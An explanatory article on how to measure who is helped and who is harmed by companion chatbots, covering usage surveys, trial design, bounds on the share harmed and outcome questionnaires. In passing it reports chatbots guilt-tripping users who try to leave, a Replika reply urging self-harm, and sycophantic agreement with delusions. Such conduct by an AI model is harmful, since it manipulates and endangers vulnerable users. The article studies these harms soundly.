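# Measuring who is helped and who is harmed by companion chatbots

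## Companion chatbots, their users and the meaning of a net effect

A companion chatbot is an AI system that people use for company, emotional support or romance. Some companies build products for this purpose. On Replika, which launched in 2017, users design a virtual friend and can pay to make it a partner or spouse. On Character.AI, they choose from a large cast of personas. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, distinguishes these products from ordinary AI assistants by their empathetic rather than neutral tone, their lack of a task to finish, and their makers' aim of supporting a long-term bond. De Freitas puts Character.AI at 28 million active users and Replika at 2.5 million. XiaoIce, a Chinese service, has more than 660 million.

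Researchers disagree about whether companion chatbots are good for people. According to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, a May 2025 overview, a growing number of them suspect that a companion can help or harm depending on the person, how they use it, and the software. If they are right, a study that reports only the average effect on users leaves out most of what a parent, clinician or regulator would want to know.

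### Who uses chatbots for company

Much of the use of AI for companionship takes place on products designed for other purposes. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,026 UK adults, a sample matched to the census, before enrolling them in a trial. A third (33%) had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of these users (68%) had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT, while 5% had used a product designed for companionship. Similarly, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a US poll by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that among adults who use AI for social, emotional or personal ends, 83% had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and 8% had used Character.AI.

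Companionship use means using any chatbot for social or emotional ends rather than for tasks, and a study confined to Replika would miss most of it. There is still a case for analysing companion apps and general-purpose assistants separately. In research that De Freitas summarises, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the assistant below every human relationship. But the gap may be closing. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for friendly, relationship-building behaviour, and the scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

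Estimates of how common companionship use is depend heavily on what the pollster counts. The Elon poll found that 27% of US adult internet users qualified, but its definition includes people who use AI "to amuse or entertain themselves", which was the most common purpose by a wide margin. Only a fifth of the 27%, or about 5% of adult internet users, had turned to AI when feeling lonely.

The same caution applies to figures for young people, because the larger ones usually measure something other than use for companionship. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in the United States. Of those who use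 AI, 37% had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, or roughly a third of the whole sample. *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (Youth AI Safety Institute, 2026) gives higher figures, nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds and 73% of 13-year-olds, but these include any use of a chatbot in a child's free time. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (Common Sense Media, 2025) counts anyone aged 13 to 17 who had ever tried one. According to De Freitas's summary of that survey, about a third had used them for some form of social interaction.

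### Compensation and displacement

One expectation is that chatbots make up for missing company. De Freitas draws on attachment theory, which concerns how people seek safety in others. People are more likely to bond with objects or celebrities when those close to them fail to provide security, and a chatbot has advantages over both because it answers, is available at any hour and does not seem to judge. Users' own accounts are consistent with this. When an app called Soulmate closed in 2023, the communications researcher Jaime Banks heard from dozens of its users. Many had subscribed after a loss or a period of isolation, or described themselves as introverted or autistic, and they had found the companion a more satisfying friend than the people they had met. Some users may also gain practice. Four in ten children who use AI had rehearsed conversations or social skills with it, according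 to Common Sense Media. If chatbots help mainly by making up for missing company, people with the least company should gain the most.

The rival expectation is that chatbots displace human contact. Time spent talking to a chatbot can't be spent with other people, and someone who has already talked through their day with one has less reason to call a friend, who may be busy or in a bad mood. De Freitas proposes that chatbots may also displace care for other people. An audit of five companion platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, such as making them feel guilty for neglecting the companion, and users who respond by looking after the chatbot may have less care left for people. Experimental evidence also supports displacement. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a four-week French trial with 12,365 adults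 in which those assigned to chatbot conversations became lonelier, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. The displacement hypothesis does not by itself determine whether the harm should fall on people who have human contact to give up or on those whose few contacts are easily lost.

Surveys cannot show whether loneliness leads people to use chatbots or chatbot use makes them lonelier. In the Common Sense Media sample, 54% of children who use AI daily feel lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who use it less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media offers both explanations: lonely children may be seeking support from AI, or heavy use may be crowding out healthier ways of coping. Gallup found the same link among 15- to 22-year-olds and noted the same limitation. Both explanations could be true, since a chatbot could occupy one person's otherwise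 empty evening and displace another person's plans.

### One user, two outcomes

Ruth, an invented user, is 58, recently widowed and new in her town. She starts talking to ChatGPT in the evenings. On a loneliness questionnaire that runs from 8 to 32, where higher means lonelier, she scores 24 on the day she starts and 20 four weeks later. She feels better and credits the chatbot. But in the second week a neighbour took her to a choir. Without the chatbot, she would have gone to the pub with the other singers after rehearsal and scored 18 at the end of the four weeks.

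Ruth then has two outcomes for the same month, 20 with the chatbot and 18 without it. The individual effect is the difference between them:

effect for Ruth = outcome with the chatbot − outcome without it = 20 − 18 = +2 points of loneliness

Ruth's loneliness fell during the month she used the chatbot, but it would have fallen further without it, so the chatbot made her lonelier than she would otherwise have been. Nobody, including Ruth, can observe this effect, because the month without the chatbot never happened. Her before-and-after scores wrongly suggest that the chatbot helped, and her own opinion might be wrong too, so self-reports need to be treated with care. In the Elon poll, 77% of companionship users said they often or sometimes feel better after using AI and 16% said they feel worse, but neither figure measures how many users were helped or harmed.

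Researchers can use random assignment to estimate the average effect, which is the mean of the individual effects over a stated population. Suppose that 2,000 people volunteer and a coin toss decides which of them get the chatbot for four weeks. The toss is unrelated to widowhood, choir membership or temperament, so the two groups of about 1,000 differ only by chance, and researchers can use the group without the chatbot to estimate how the other group would have fared without it. If mean loneliness ends at 20.4 with the chatbot and 20.0 without, the estimated average effect is +0.4 points. If the volunteers had chosen for themselves, lonelier people might have picked the chatbot, and the gap would combine the chatbot's effect with differences that existed beforehand, a problem called selection.

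Whether 0.4 points is a lot depends on the scale. To compare results across questionnaires, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around the mean. If the SD is 5 points, the effect is 0.4 ÷ 5 = 0.08 SD, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 53rd. That shift is small for one person but may matter across millions of users.

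The estimate also carries chance error, because a different run of coin tosses would have produced somewhat different groups. A 95% confidence interval expresses this error. If researchers repeated the trial many times and computed the interval each time, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true average effect. With 1,000 people in each group and an SD of 5, the interval here runs from about −0.01 to 0.17 SD, so the trial would be compatible with no effect or with an effect twice as large as the estimate. In a real study, Kirk and colleagues estimate that a month with a warmer rather than a colder chatbot changed emotional health by −0.02 SD, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.06, which is compatible with a slight harm, a slight benefit or no effect.

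### Who might be more at risk

In this field, a vulnerability is a characteristic that a user had before starting to use a chatbot and that someone expects to make harm more likely or more severe. Researchers and clinicians have proposed quite a few.

The most obvious risk factors are a small social network and loneliness, which are distinct. Network size is how many people a person can call on, while loneliness is the feeling of lacking company, which even someone with a busy social life can have. In both cases, the fear is that the chatbot will become the person's main relationship and nobody will be close enough to notice.

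For people with depression or at risk of psychosis (losing touch with reality), the content of the conversations is a separate concern. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers behind the French trial, told Osmonbekov that talking to an AI may in some cases reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, to which people with depression are already prone. If someone at risk of psychosis has a delusion, a chatbot could go along with it where a friend would question it. In the Elon poll, 35% of companionship users said their chatbot at times agrees with them too much, and 15% said it makes them feel less in touch with reality. These answers make the concern plausible but don't measure psychosis.

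Attachment style is a person's habitual way of relying on others. De Freitas describes how people may become anxious and seek constant reassurance when those they rely on respond inconsistently. A chatbot can reassure them without limit until an update changes its personality. De Freitas also lists adolescents, whose sensitivity to social signals develops before their impulse control, and older people who have lost the family or pets they used to look after. Ruth would fit the list in two ways, as a widow and as a newcomer with few friends.

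Each of these is a hypothesis about who is harmed, but in most cases the same people may instead benefit. If the compensation hypothesis is right, isolated people benefit. Linnea Laestadius, a public-health researcher, and her colleagues read nearly 600 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2021 in which Replika users discussed mental health. Many users with existing conditions praised the app for its support, but when one user asked whether to cut themselves with a razor, the app replied that they should. Posts like these show that people with mental-health conditions can have very good and very bad experiences, but not whether they do worse with the app than without it.

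To test such a hypothesis, a researcher needs the subgroup effect, which is the average effect among people who share a characteristic. That characteristic must be measured before use begins, because the chatbot might change it. Suppose that depressed volunteers in the invented trial end the month at 25 on the loneliness scale, whether or not they had the chatbot, while the others end at 19 either way. Depression is then a predictor, because depressed volunteers end up lonelier with or without the chatbot, but the chatbot has no average effect in either subgroup. Depression would be a moderator if the size or direction of the effect depended on it, for instance if depressed people ended at 26 with the chatbot and 24 without, while the others showed no difference. A company or a regulator needs to identify moderators to know whom to protect from the product. Predictors are much easier to find,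 and studies reporting that "vulnerable users fare worse" have often found only a predictor.

### What a net effect adds up

The net effect of a chatbot is the sum of gains and losses over all its users, with stated weights. Written out, with each person's individual effect signed so that a gain is positive:

net effect = (weight × effect for user 1) + (weight × effect for user 2) + … and so on for every user

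If every user has a weight of 1, the net effect is the average effect multiplied by the number of users. Someone who thinks severe harm to one person outweighs mild comfort to many will choose different weights and has to defend them. Even with fixed weights, the weighted sum has no definite value until the researcher specifies what chatbot use is compared with, for whom, and over what period.

A chatbot's effect depends on what the user would do without it. Ruth might watch television, phone her sister or join a choir. In experiments that De Freitas cites, an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube did and about as much as a conversation with a stranger, while in another study daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer worked better than texting with a chatbot. These findings need not conflict, since they compare chatbots with different alternatives. Rose Guingrich,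 a psychologist at Princeton University who has compared new companion users with people given word puzzles, asks of heavy users: "What are these individuals' alternatives and how accessible are those alternatives?" A friendly peer is a fair comparison for a charity deciding whether to fund a befriending scheme, but the wrong one for a housebound person whom no peer is going to text.

The population needs to be defined just as precisely. In the UK sample, 33% had used AI for company or support in the past year and 4% did so daily, so an average over everyone who has tried it mostly reflects light users. The population differs again in trials. In the French experiment, researchers assigned people to hold personal conversations with a chatbot, and many of those people might never have started one on their own. The result is evidence about what would happen if such use spread through the adult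 population, but weaker evidence about people who sought out a companion.

The net effect can be positive over one period and negative over another. A conversation may lift someone's mood for an hour, but having one every evening for a year may lead them to lose a friend. An awkward first week may also lead to a useful habit. The French trial and the one by Kirk and colleagues both lasted about four weeks, whereas more than half of the companionship users in the Elon poll had been using their chatbots for a year or longer. A researcher who had made all three choices might ask how much another six months of talking to ChatGPT about personal matters changes loneliness among UK adults who already do so every week, compared with six months in which they use it only for work.

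## How an average effect can hide harm

A trial can estimate a chatbot's average effect for a given comparison, population and period. That average can hide harm to some people, although it is often used to judge whether the chatbot harms anyone. An average close to zero could mean that the chatbot does nothing, or that it helps many people slightly and hurts a few badly.

### One user in ten

Take an invented population of users and a wellbeing scale on which higher is better. A month with the chatbot raises the wellbeing of 90% of users by 0.10 SD and lowers that of the other 10% by 0.60 SD. The average effect is:

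(0.90 × 0.10) + (0.10 × −0.60) = 0.09 − 0.06 = +0.03 SD

The gain is slight, moving a typical person from the 50th percentile of wellbeing to the 54th. The loss is much larger, with a typical member of the harmed tenth falling from the 50th percentile to the 27th. In a trial with 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect would run from about −0.06 to 0.12 SD. The researchers would report no evidence of harm, and a press release would probably shorten that to "no harm", even though 100,000 of every million users would be substantially worse off.

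A larger trial would not make the harmed tenth any easier to see. With 100,000 people in each group, the confidence interval would shrink to between 0.02 and 0.04 SD, and the researchers would correctly conclude that the chatbot improves wellbeing on average.

The same arithmetic can hide a benefit. Suppose the 20% of users who are isolated gain 0.40 SD because the chatbot gives them company, while the other 80% lose 0.10 SD because it takes up time they would have spent with friends. Averaged over all users, the gains and losses are each 0.08 SD, so the average effect is zero. A charity whose clients are nearly all isolated might read the null result and drop a service that would have helped them. A positive average also doesn't mean that most people gain. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) includes an example in which the average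 effect is positive but only 49.75% of people do better with the treatment.

Published averages for companion chatbots look much like these invented ones. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. It found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness or social health. Since 155 people completed the study, the margin of error on such a comparison is about ±0.3 SD. With a far larger sample, Kirk and colleagues estimated that a warmer rather than a colder chatbot changed social health by 0.04 SD (interval −0.02 to 0.10). Either result could have come from a population in which a tenth of the people were harmed.

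### Why a trial cannot reveal who was harmed

As with Ruth, researchers see each participant's outcome either with the chatbot or without it, never both. This gives them two distributions of scores, one for each group, but they can't match a person's score in one group to the score that person would have had in the other.

In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) studies the "fraction negatively affected", the share of people whose outcome is worse with an intervention than without it. Suppose that 50% of a website's users click a button under the old design and 50% click it under the new one, so the average effect is zero. The new design may have changed nobody's behaviour, or it may have stopped everyone who would have clicked under the old design and won over everyone else. The data would look the same in both cases, so no sample is large enough to tell them apart. Kallus proves that data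 determine the fraction only in degenerate cases, where people with the same measured characteristics all have the same outcome in at least one of the two conditions.

The data can still rule some values out. Suppose that 30% of people are lonely at the end of a month without the chatbot and 28% are lonely at the end of a month with it. Everyone falls into one of four groups, and the trial fixes only certain sums of them. Three of the many possibilities are:

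| Share of users | Nobody harmed | Some harmed | Most harm possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely with or without the chatbot | 28% | 18% | 0% |
| Lonely only without it (helped) | 2% | 12% | 30% |
| Lonely only with it (harmed) | 0% | 10% | 28% |
| Lonely in neither case | 70% | 60% | 42% |

In every column, the first two rows add up to the 30% who are lonely without the chatbot, and the first and third rows add up to the 28% who are lonely with it. The share helped always exceeds the share harmed by two percentage points. The share harmed cannot exceed 28%, because everyone whom the chatbot makes lonely is among the people who are lonely with it. It also cannot exceed 70%, the share who would have been fine without the chatbot, but here the 28% limit is the tighter one. In general:

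lowest possible share harmed = share lonely with the chatbot − share lonely without it (or zero, if that is negative)

highest possible share harmed = share lonely with the chatbot, or share not lonely without it, whichever is smaller

*Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits Gadbury and colleagues with first deriving these limits, in 2004. A treatment with a large average benefit can still harm many people. In an example from *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), the numbers imply that 49% of people do well with a treatment and 21% without it. The treatment must then benefit between 28% and 49% of people, and may harm between 0% and 21%.

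The upper limit of 28% is possible but unlikely. The share harmed would be that high only if the chatbot cured every lonely person and made many other people lonely. Loneliness tends to persist, so someone who would be lonely without the chatbot is probably more likely than others to be lonely with it. If the two outcomes were unrelated, the share harmed would be 70% × 28%, or about 20%, and any persistence would make it lower. It is reasonable to assume that loneliness persists in this way, but no trial can check it.

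The limits also change how one should read a figure from the trial by Kirk and colleagues, who tracked how much participants liked their chatbot and how sad they felt each week when the conversations ended. In 23% of participants, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign of developing dependency. They calculate that for every 23 people who talk to a warmer rather than a colder chatbot, one additional person shows this pattern. This figure comes from the difference between the two groups: the reported odds ratio implies that roughly 25% of people with the warmer chatbot and 21% with the colder one showed the pattern. Chance error aside, one in 23 is therefore the smallest share of people in whom the warmer chatbot could have caused the pattern. The largest is about one in four, if it also prevented the pattern in many others.

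For questionnaire scores, the method compares the groups at every possible cut-off. If the share of people scoring below some cut-off is five percentage points larger with the chatbot, the chatbot must have lowered the scores of at least 5% of people. If the share scoring above some cut-off is five points larger, the chatbot must have raised the scores of at least 5%, so it lowered the scores of at most 95%. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (Yan, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which uses the largest gap in each direction.

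The formula gives very wide limits for the population with the harmed tenth. If wellbeing follows a bell curve and the harm affects people at all levels of wellbeing alike, even an infinitely large trial would put the share harmed between 0.1% and 98.5%, although the true share is 10%. The upper limit is so high because the formula counts any drop, however small, and nearly everyone could have dropped slightly while a few people rose a lot. Counting only drops of at least half an SD lowers the upper limit to about 79%, but the lower limit then falls to almost zero.

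### How measured characteristics narrow the range

Researchers can tighten the limits by calculating them separately for people who differed before the trial and then adding up the results. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 participants in the loneliness example were already lonely at the start:

| At the start | Lonely at the end without the chatbot | Lonely at the end with it | Fewest made lonely | Most made lonely |
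|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 lonely people | 240 | 210 | 0 | 60 |
| 700 other people | 60 | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| All 1,000 | 300 | 280 | 10 | 130 |

Among the 300 people who started out lonely, only 60 would not have been lonely without the chatbot, so it made at most 60 of them lonely. Among the other 700, only 70 are lonely with the chatbot, so it made at most 70 of them lonely. The upper limit on the share of all people the chatbot made lonely therefore falls from 28% to 13%. The lower limit rises from zero to 1%, because loneliness increased among people who weren't lonely at the start. If these shares are exact, the chatbot must have made some people lonely, even though it reduced loneliness overall.

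Measuring a characteristic that predicts loneliness well lowers the upper limit, even if the chatbot affects everyone alike, because it leaves few people whose outcome is hard to predict. The lower limit rises only if the characteristic is a moderator that identifies a subgroup harmed on average. To show that harm exists, a study therefore needs to measure plausible moderators. In a real trial, each of these shares also has chance error, which grows as the subgroups get smaller.

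Kallus tried the method on a French experiment with unemployed people, who received standard benefits or counselling from either a public agency or a private firm. The experiment measured whether they found work within six months. Moving people from private to public counselling had a slightly positive average effect, so a government might have made the switch, especially if it saved money. Without background characteristics, the lower limit on the share of people harmed by the switch was zero. With them, it was above zero, even after allowing for chance error, although the characteristics were not very informative. There must therefore have been some people who would find work with private counselling but not with public counselling. Kallus adds that nobody can tell from the data who these people are, for the same reason that nobody can tell how many there are.

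Subgroup averages can also hide harm. Yan and colleagues point out that the average effect in a subgroup is still a comparison of two means. A chatbot that helps widows on average may still harm some of them, just as a positive average for all users may hide harm to widows.

*Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with about 4,500 clients of a pawnshop lender in Mexico City. Some had the usual flexible loan, and others had to repay in three monthly instalments, with a small fee for late payment. The instalments cut borrowers' average costs by 19%, but the researchers calculated that the share of borrowers whose costs rose could be anywhere from 4% to 72%.

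DiTraglia and colleagues then assumed rank invariance, meaning that each person would rank the same in outcomes with or without the intervention. On that assumption, about 90% of borrowers gained. They also used survey answers to estimate average effects for many kinds of borrower. Among people who would have turned down the instalment plan, only about 1% belonged to a group that it harmed on average. They caution that this does not mean 99% of individuals gained, because people with the same survey answers may respond differently.

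Researchers running a chatbot trial should report the wide range first and be wary of assuming rank invariance, which means that the hundredth-loneliest person without the chatbot would also be the hundredth-loneliest with it. A chatbot that comforts one isolated person and pulls another away from their friends will change their order.

### What a change in spread can show

Most trial reports give the standard deviation of scores in each group, but few readers look at it. If a chatbot changed everyone's score by the same amount, the spread of scores would stay the same. A difference in spread between the groups is a sign that the effect varies from person to person. Howes and Chapman (2024), in *Understanding variability*, warn psychiatric researchers that comparing only the means can cause them to miss important effects and subgroups.

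Volkmann (2020), in *On the Relationship between Treatment Effect Heterogeneity and the Variability Ratio*, works out how much the spread can reveal. Scores with the chatbot are scores without it plus the individual effects, and adding a varying quantity to a set of scores cannot change their SD by more than the SD of that quantity. It follows that:

difference between the two groups' SDs ≤ SD of the individual effects ≤ sum of the two groups' SDs

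Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects*, compared the spread of depression scores between the two groups in a trial of online therapy. Four months after the start, the standard deviation (SD) on a scale from 0 to 63 was 11.2 among people who had received therapy and 13.5 among those still waiting for it. Taken at face value, this means the SD of the individual effects was at least 2.3 points, while the group means differed by 7.5 points. The evidence was weak because chance alone would produce a gap in spread this large about one time in 18. Much of the gap disappeared when they accounted for how depressed people had been at the start, which fits the original trial's finding that therapy helped severely depressed people more. They also pooled 11 trials of computer-based treatments for depression and found that the variance (the SD squared)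 was 18% lower in the treated groups, with an interval from 33% lower to no difference.

The spread of scores can also change for more ordinary reasons, as Mills and colleagues explain. Scores bunch together when many people approach the bottom of a scale. On a loneliness scale that starts at 8, for example, someone who already scores 8 can't score any lower. Some participants also don't follow the treatment, and on some measures the spread rises and falls with the mean. Volkmann's inequality still holds in these cases, but the variation may come from the questionnaire or from uneven use rather than from differences in how people respond to the same treatment.

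Equal spreads are much weaker evidence than unequal ones, because a treatment can affect people very differently without changing the spread of outcomes. Volkmann simulated 10,000 people given a treatment with an average effect of zero. The individual effects had as large an SD as the outcomes, yet the spread of outcomes stayed the same. By construction, the treatment harmed about half of these people, and about one in six lost more than one SD. The spread didn't change because people who would have done badly without the treatment tended to gain, while those who would have done well tended to lose. A chatbot that relieved isolation in some people and displaced friendships in others could produce the same pattern.

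Comparing spreads would not reliably reveal the harmed tenth either. The individual effects in that population have an SD of 0.21. If the harm is unrelated to how people would have fared without the chatbot, the spread of wellbeing rises by only about 2%, well within chance error for a trial with 1,000 people in each group. If the harmed people would have averaged 1 SD below everyone's mean without the chatbot, the spread rises by about 9%, and the same trial would probably detect it. The comparison is worth making because it takes almost no effort, and it works best when harm falls on people who were already doing badly.

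### Three ways harm goes missing

A trial's results can hide harm because gains cancel it out, the harmed group is too small to shift the average, or the people at risk are missing from the final data. These problems need different remedies.

In the population where a tenth of people are harmed, the benefits to others cancel out the harm in the average, and recruiting more people of the same kind does not reveal it. Effects can also cancel within a single person. A chatbot may comfort someone directly but harm them indirectly by reducing the time they spend with friends. Yan and colleagues separate direct from indirect effects and construct a population in which nobody is worse off overall, although the direct effect harms half the people and the indirect effect harms the other half. Researchers running a chatbot trial would miss this kind of harm if they measured only loneliness. They would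 also need to measure contact with other people, because the comfort might fade before the friendships recovered.

An average effect can hide harm even when no one benefits, because users who are unaffected dilute it. Suppose a chatbot lowers the wellbeing of 1% of users by one standard deviation (SD) and has no effect on the rest. The average effect is −0.01 SD. A trial with 1,000 people in each group would include about ten of the harmed users in its chatbot group, and its margin of error would be nine times the size of the average effect. A bigger trial could in principle detect the average harm, but it would need more than 150,000 people in each group to have a good chance of doing so. Recruiting more of the people thought to be at risk is cheaper, and researchers can use platform records to study rare severe events.

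Representative samples are especially likely to dilute harm to a small vulnerable group, because they include that group only in proportion to its share of the population. Kirk and colleagues suggest that displacement of healthier activities may explain the lack of benefit better than direct harm does. But they acknowledge that they studied a general population, and they cite reports of mental-health crises among users as evidence that chatbots can directly harm vulnerable people.

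People are often missing from a study's results because its entry rules excluded them. *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) describes a pilot of a chatbot for people with symptoms of depression or anxiety. The pilot excluded anyone with a psychotic disorder, a severe drug or alcohol problem or active suicidal thoughts. This was sensible, since they may need urgent care, but the results cannot show whether the chatbot is safe for them. The final sample of 299 also included only people who completed at least one follow-up assessment, so it would have left out anyone who felt worse and quit before then.

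People also drop out or are excluded after a study begins. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial in which 2,539 adults enrolled and 981 (39%) completed the study. The researchers excluded observations from people who skipped the daily task for three days in a row within a week or who sent fewer than ten messages per session on average. Rules like these ensure that the remaining participants used the chatbot, but they would also remove someone who stopped because they found the conversations upsetting.

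Dropout can greatly change the estimated average effect. If half of the harmed tenth left the trial and were otherwise like everyone else, the estimate would rise from +0.03 to +0.06 SD. If all of them left, it would be +0.10 SD, and everyone remaining would appear to gain. The limits on the share harmed don't correct for this because, as Kallus notes, they apply only to the population studied. When measured characteristics such as age or initial loneliness explain who is missing, researchers can give extra weight to similar people who stayed. That will not work if people left because of something nobody measured, such as a bad reaction to the chatbot in the first week.

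## Choosing outcome measures and when to take them

Even if nobody drops out, researchers can find harm only in the outcomes they measure. Most studies of companion chatbots use a small set of questionnaires, and psychologists wrote several of these long before people began talking to language models.

### The main instruments

| Instrument | What people report | Range |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, 20 items | How often they lack company, feel left out or have someone to turn to | 20 to 80, higher is lonelier |
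| UCLA scale, 8 items | A selection of the same statements | 8 to 32, or 1 to 4 as an average |
| Single loneliness item | How lonely they feel, in so many words | Varies |
| Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 items | How many relatives and friends they hear from, confide in and could ask for help | 0 to 30, or 0 to 5 as an average; higher is better connected |
| WHO-5 | Good mood, calm, energy, rest and interest over the past two weeks | 0 to 25, often rescaled to 0 to 100; higher is better |
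| PHQ-4 | Symptoms of depression and anxiety over the past two weeks | 0 to 12, higher is worse |
| Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, 6 selected items | Life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support | 1 to 7 as an average, higher is better |
| Emotional dependence | Distress at separation from the chatbot and a felt need for it | 1 to 5, higher is worse |
| Problematic use | Compulsive use that damages other parts of life | 1 to 5 or 1 to 4, higher is worse |
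| Momentary mood | How pleasant and how energetic they feel right now | Varies |
| Time with people | Hours a day spent with others in person | Usually a few bands |

Researchers usually measure loneliness with a version of the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Maes, Qualter and colleagues (2022), in *How (Not) to Measure Loneliness*, sorted its 20 statements by content. Seven concern emotional loneliness, the lack of people who are close and understanding. Eleven concern social loneliness, the lack of a wider circle. The other two, "I am an outgoing person" and "I am unhappy being so withdrawn", do not measure loneliness. A chatbot could more plausibly make someone feel understood than give them a circle of friends, so a total score may obscure an effect that is clear in the statements about emotional loneliness.

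The two common 8-item versions contain different statements. It matters which items a study used, because both off-topic statements together would supply a quarter of the score in a version that kept them. Points may also not be comparable between studies. In *The Impact of Interaction Time and Verbal Engagement with Personal Voice Assistants*, a study of older adults, researchers offered five answers to each of the 8 items instead of the usual four, and divided the total by 20, the number of questions on the full scale.

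The UCLA scale has no clinical cut-off above which a person counts as lonely. *The Role of Functional Deficits, Depression, and Cognitive Symptoms*, a study of older people in Mexico City, uses proposed bands from 20–34 points for low loneliness to 65–80 for high. Anyone reporting what share of users a chatbot made lonely has to choose a cut-off and justify it, preferably before seeing the data.

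The Lubben scale measures the size of a person's network rather than loneliness. Unlike the UCLA scale, it has a standard threshold for isolation, 12 points out of 30. *Impact of social isolation on grey matter structure and cognitive functions*, a brain-imaging study, tested that threshold. But the Lubben scale groups answers into bands such as "three or four" and "five to eight" people, so someone who goes from eight close friends to five keeps the same score. Few people's networks would change enough in four weeks to change their scores.

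Time spent with people can change faster. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed Character.AI users twice, about a year apart, and in the second survey asked how long they had spent with other people in person each day over the past week. The six possible answers ranged from less than 10 minutes to more than three hours, and time with co-workers counted. Someone with an office job could therefore stop seeing friends in the evening and still give the top answer. A trial designed to detect displacement should separately measure the time participants spend with people they choose to see.

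### Momentary relief or a lasting state

People often turn to a chatbot to feel better right away, and mood ratings taken before and after a conversation can show whether they do. But these ratings are a poor guide to how people feel in general. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a warmer chatbot left people feeling about 3 points more positive on a 100-point scale than a colder one did. The benefit shrank over the month, and emotional health at the end was no better.

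Ratings tied to conversations also miss how people feel during the rest of the day. If someone feels better after chatting at nine in the evening but worse at midnight because they never rang their sister, researchers record only the nine o'clock rating. They can fix this by asking for ratings at random times, which also lets them collect comparable ratings from people without a chatbot.

For lasting outcomes, the timing of the questionnaire matters as much as its content. The WHO-5 and the PHQ-4 both cover the past two weeks, so a participant who fills them in after one week of use is partly describing life before the chatbot. An outcome measured on the final day of a trial combines the effect of using the chatbot with the effect of losing it. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at the end of each week's conversations rose over the month, mainly because of the last week,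 when people were about to lose daily access. It would be better to take the main measurement while access continues, and to repeat it some weeks after access ends if the question is whether harm persists.

### How many items and how many outcomes

A single question about loneliness takes seconds, so people will answer it every day. It is also noisier than a longer scale. Psychologists express noise as reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Noise widens the spread of scores and so shrinks an effect in SD units:

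observed effect = true effect × √reliability

The UCLA scale has an average reliability of 0.87 in the studies that Maes and colleagues cite, so a true effect of 0.10 SD would appear as 0.093. If a single item had a reliability of 0.5, the same effect would appear as 0.071, and a trial would need twice as many people to detect it as with a perfectly reliable measure.

Short and long measures can also give different results. A pilot randomized controlled trial of therapy dog visits for 60 psychiatric inpatients measured loneliness with both a short UCLA scale and a single rating. UCLA scores fell significantly in the group visited by a dog and in a comparison group that had conversations, but the single rating fell significantly only in the conversation group. With so few patients, this may be chance. Two measures of loneliness also diverged in a survey of chatbot users by the psychologists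 Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn. One possible reason is that the UCLA statements don't use the word "lonely", so people can report a lack of company without calling themselves lonely.

Combining scales reduces noise further. Kirk and colleagues found that their four questionnaires overlapped a good deal and merged them into two scores. Emotional health drew mainly on the WHO-5, the PHQ-4 and some of the loneliness items, and social health on the remaining loneliness items and the Lubben scale. Merging makes sense when the items move together, but a composite can hide a trade-off that a chatbot might cause. Zhang and colleagues averaged six items from the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, one for each aspect of wellbeing. If a chatbot raised "I feel good most of the time" and lowered "I feel a sense of belonging in my community" by one point each, the average would stay the same. Researchers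 who use a composite should also publish the results for each item.

Keeping outcomes separate creates a different problem, because more tests mean more false alarms. Consider *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. The trial varied the way people communicated with the chatbot (by text or with one of two voices) and the kind of conversation they had, and it had four outcomes: loneliness, social interaction, emotional dependence and problematic use. Two factors and four outcomes make eight main tests. If neither factor had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% level would be:

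1 − 0.95⁸ = 34%

In fact, the researchers detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

The simplest protection against false alarms is to name one primary outcome in advance and base the conclusion on it. Researchers can instead test several outcomes and correct for the number of tests. Kirk and colleagues controlled the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. In the standard procedure, researchers rank the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with its rank divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. Suppose four outcomes have p-values of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.30. The limits for four tests are 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first two results are significant, but the third, which would have been significant if tested alone, is not.

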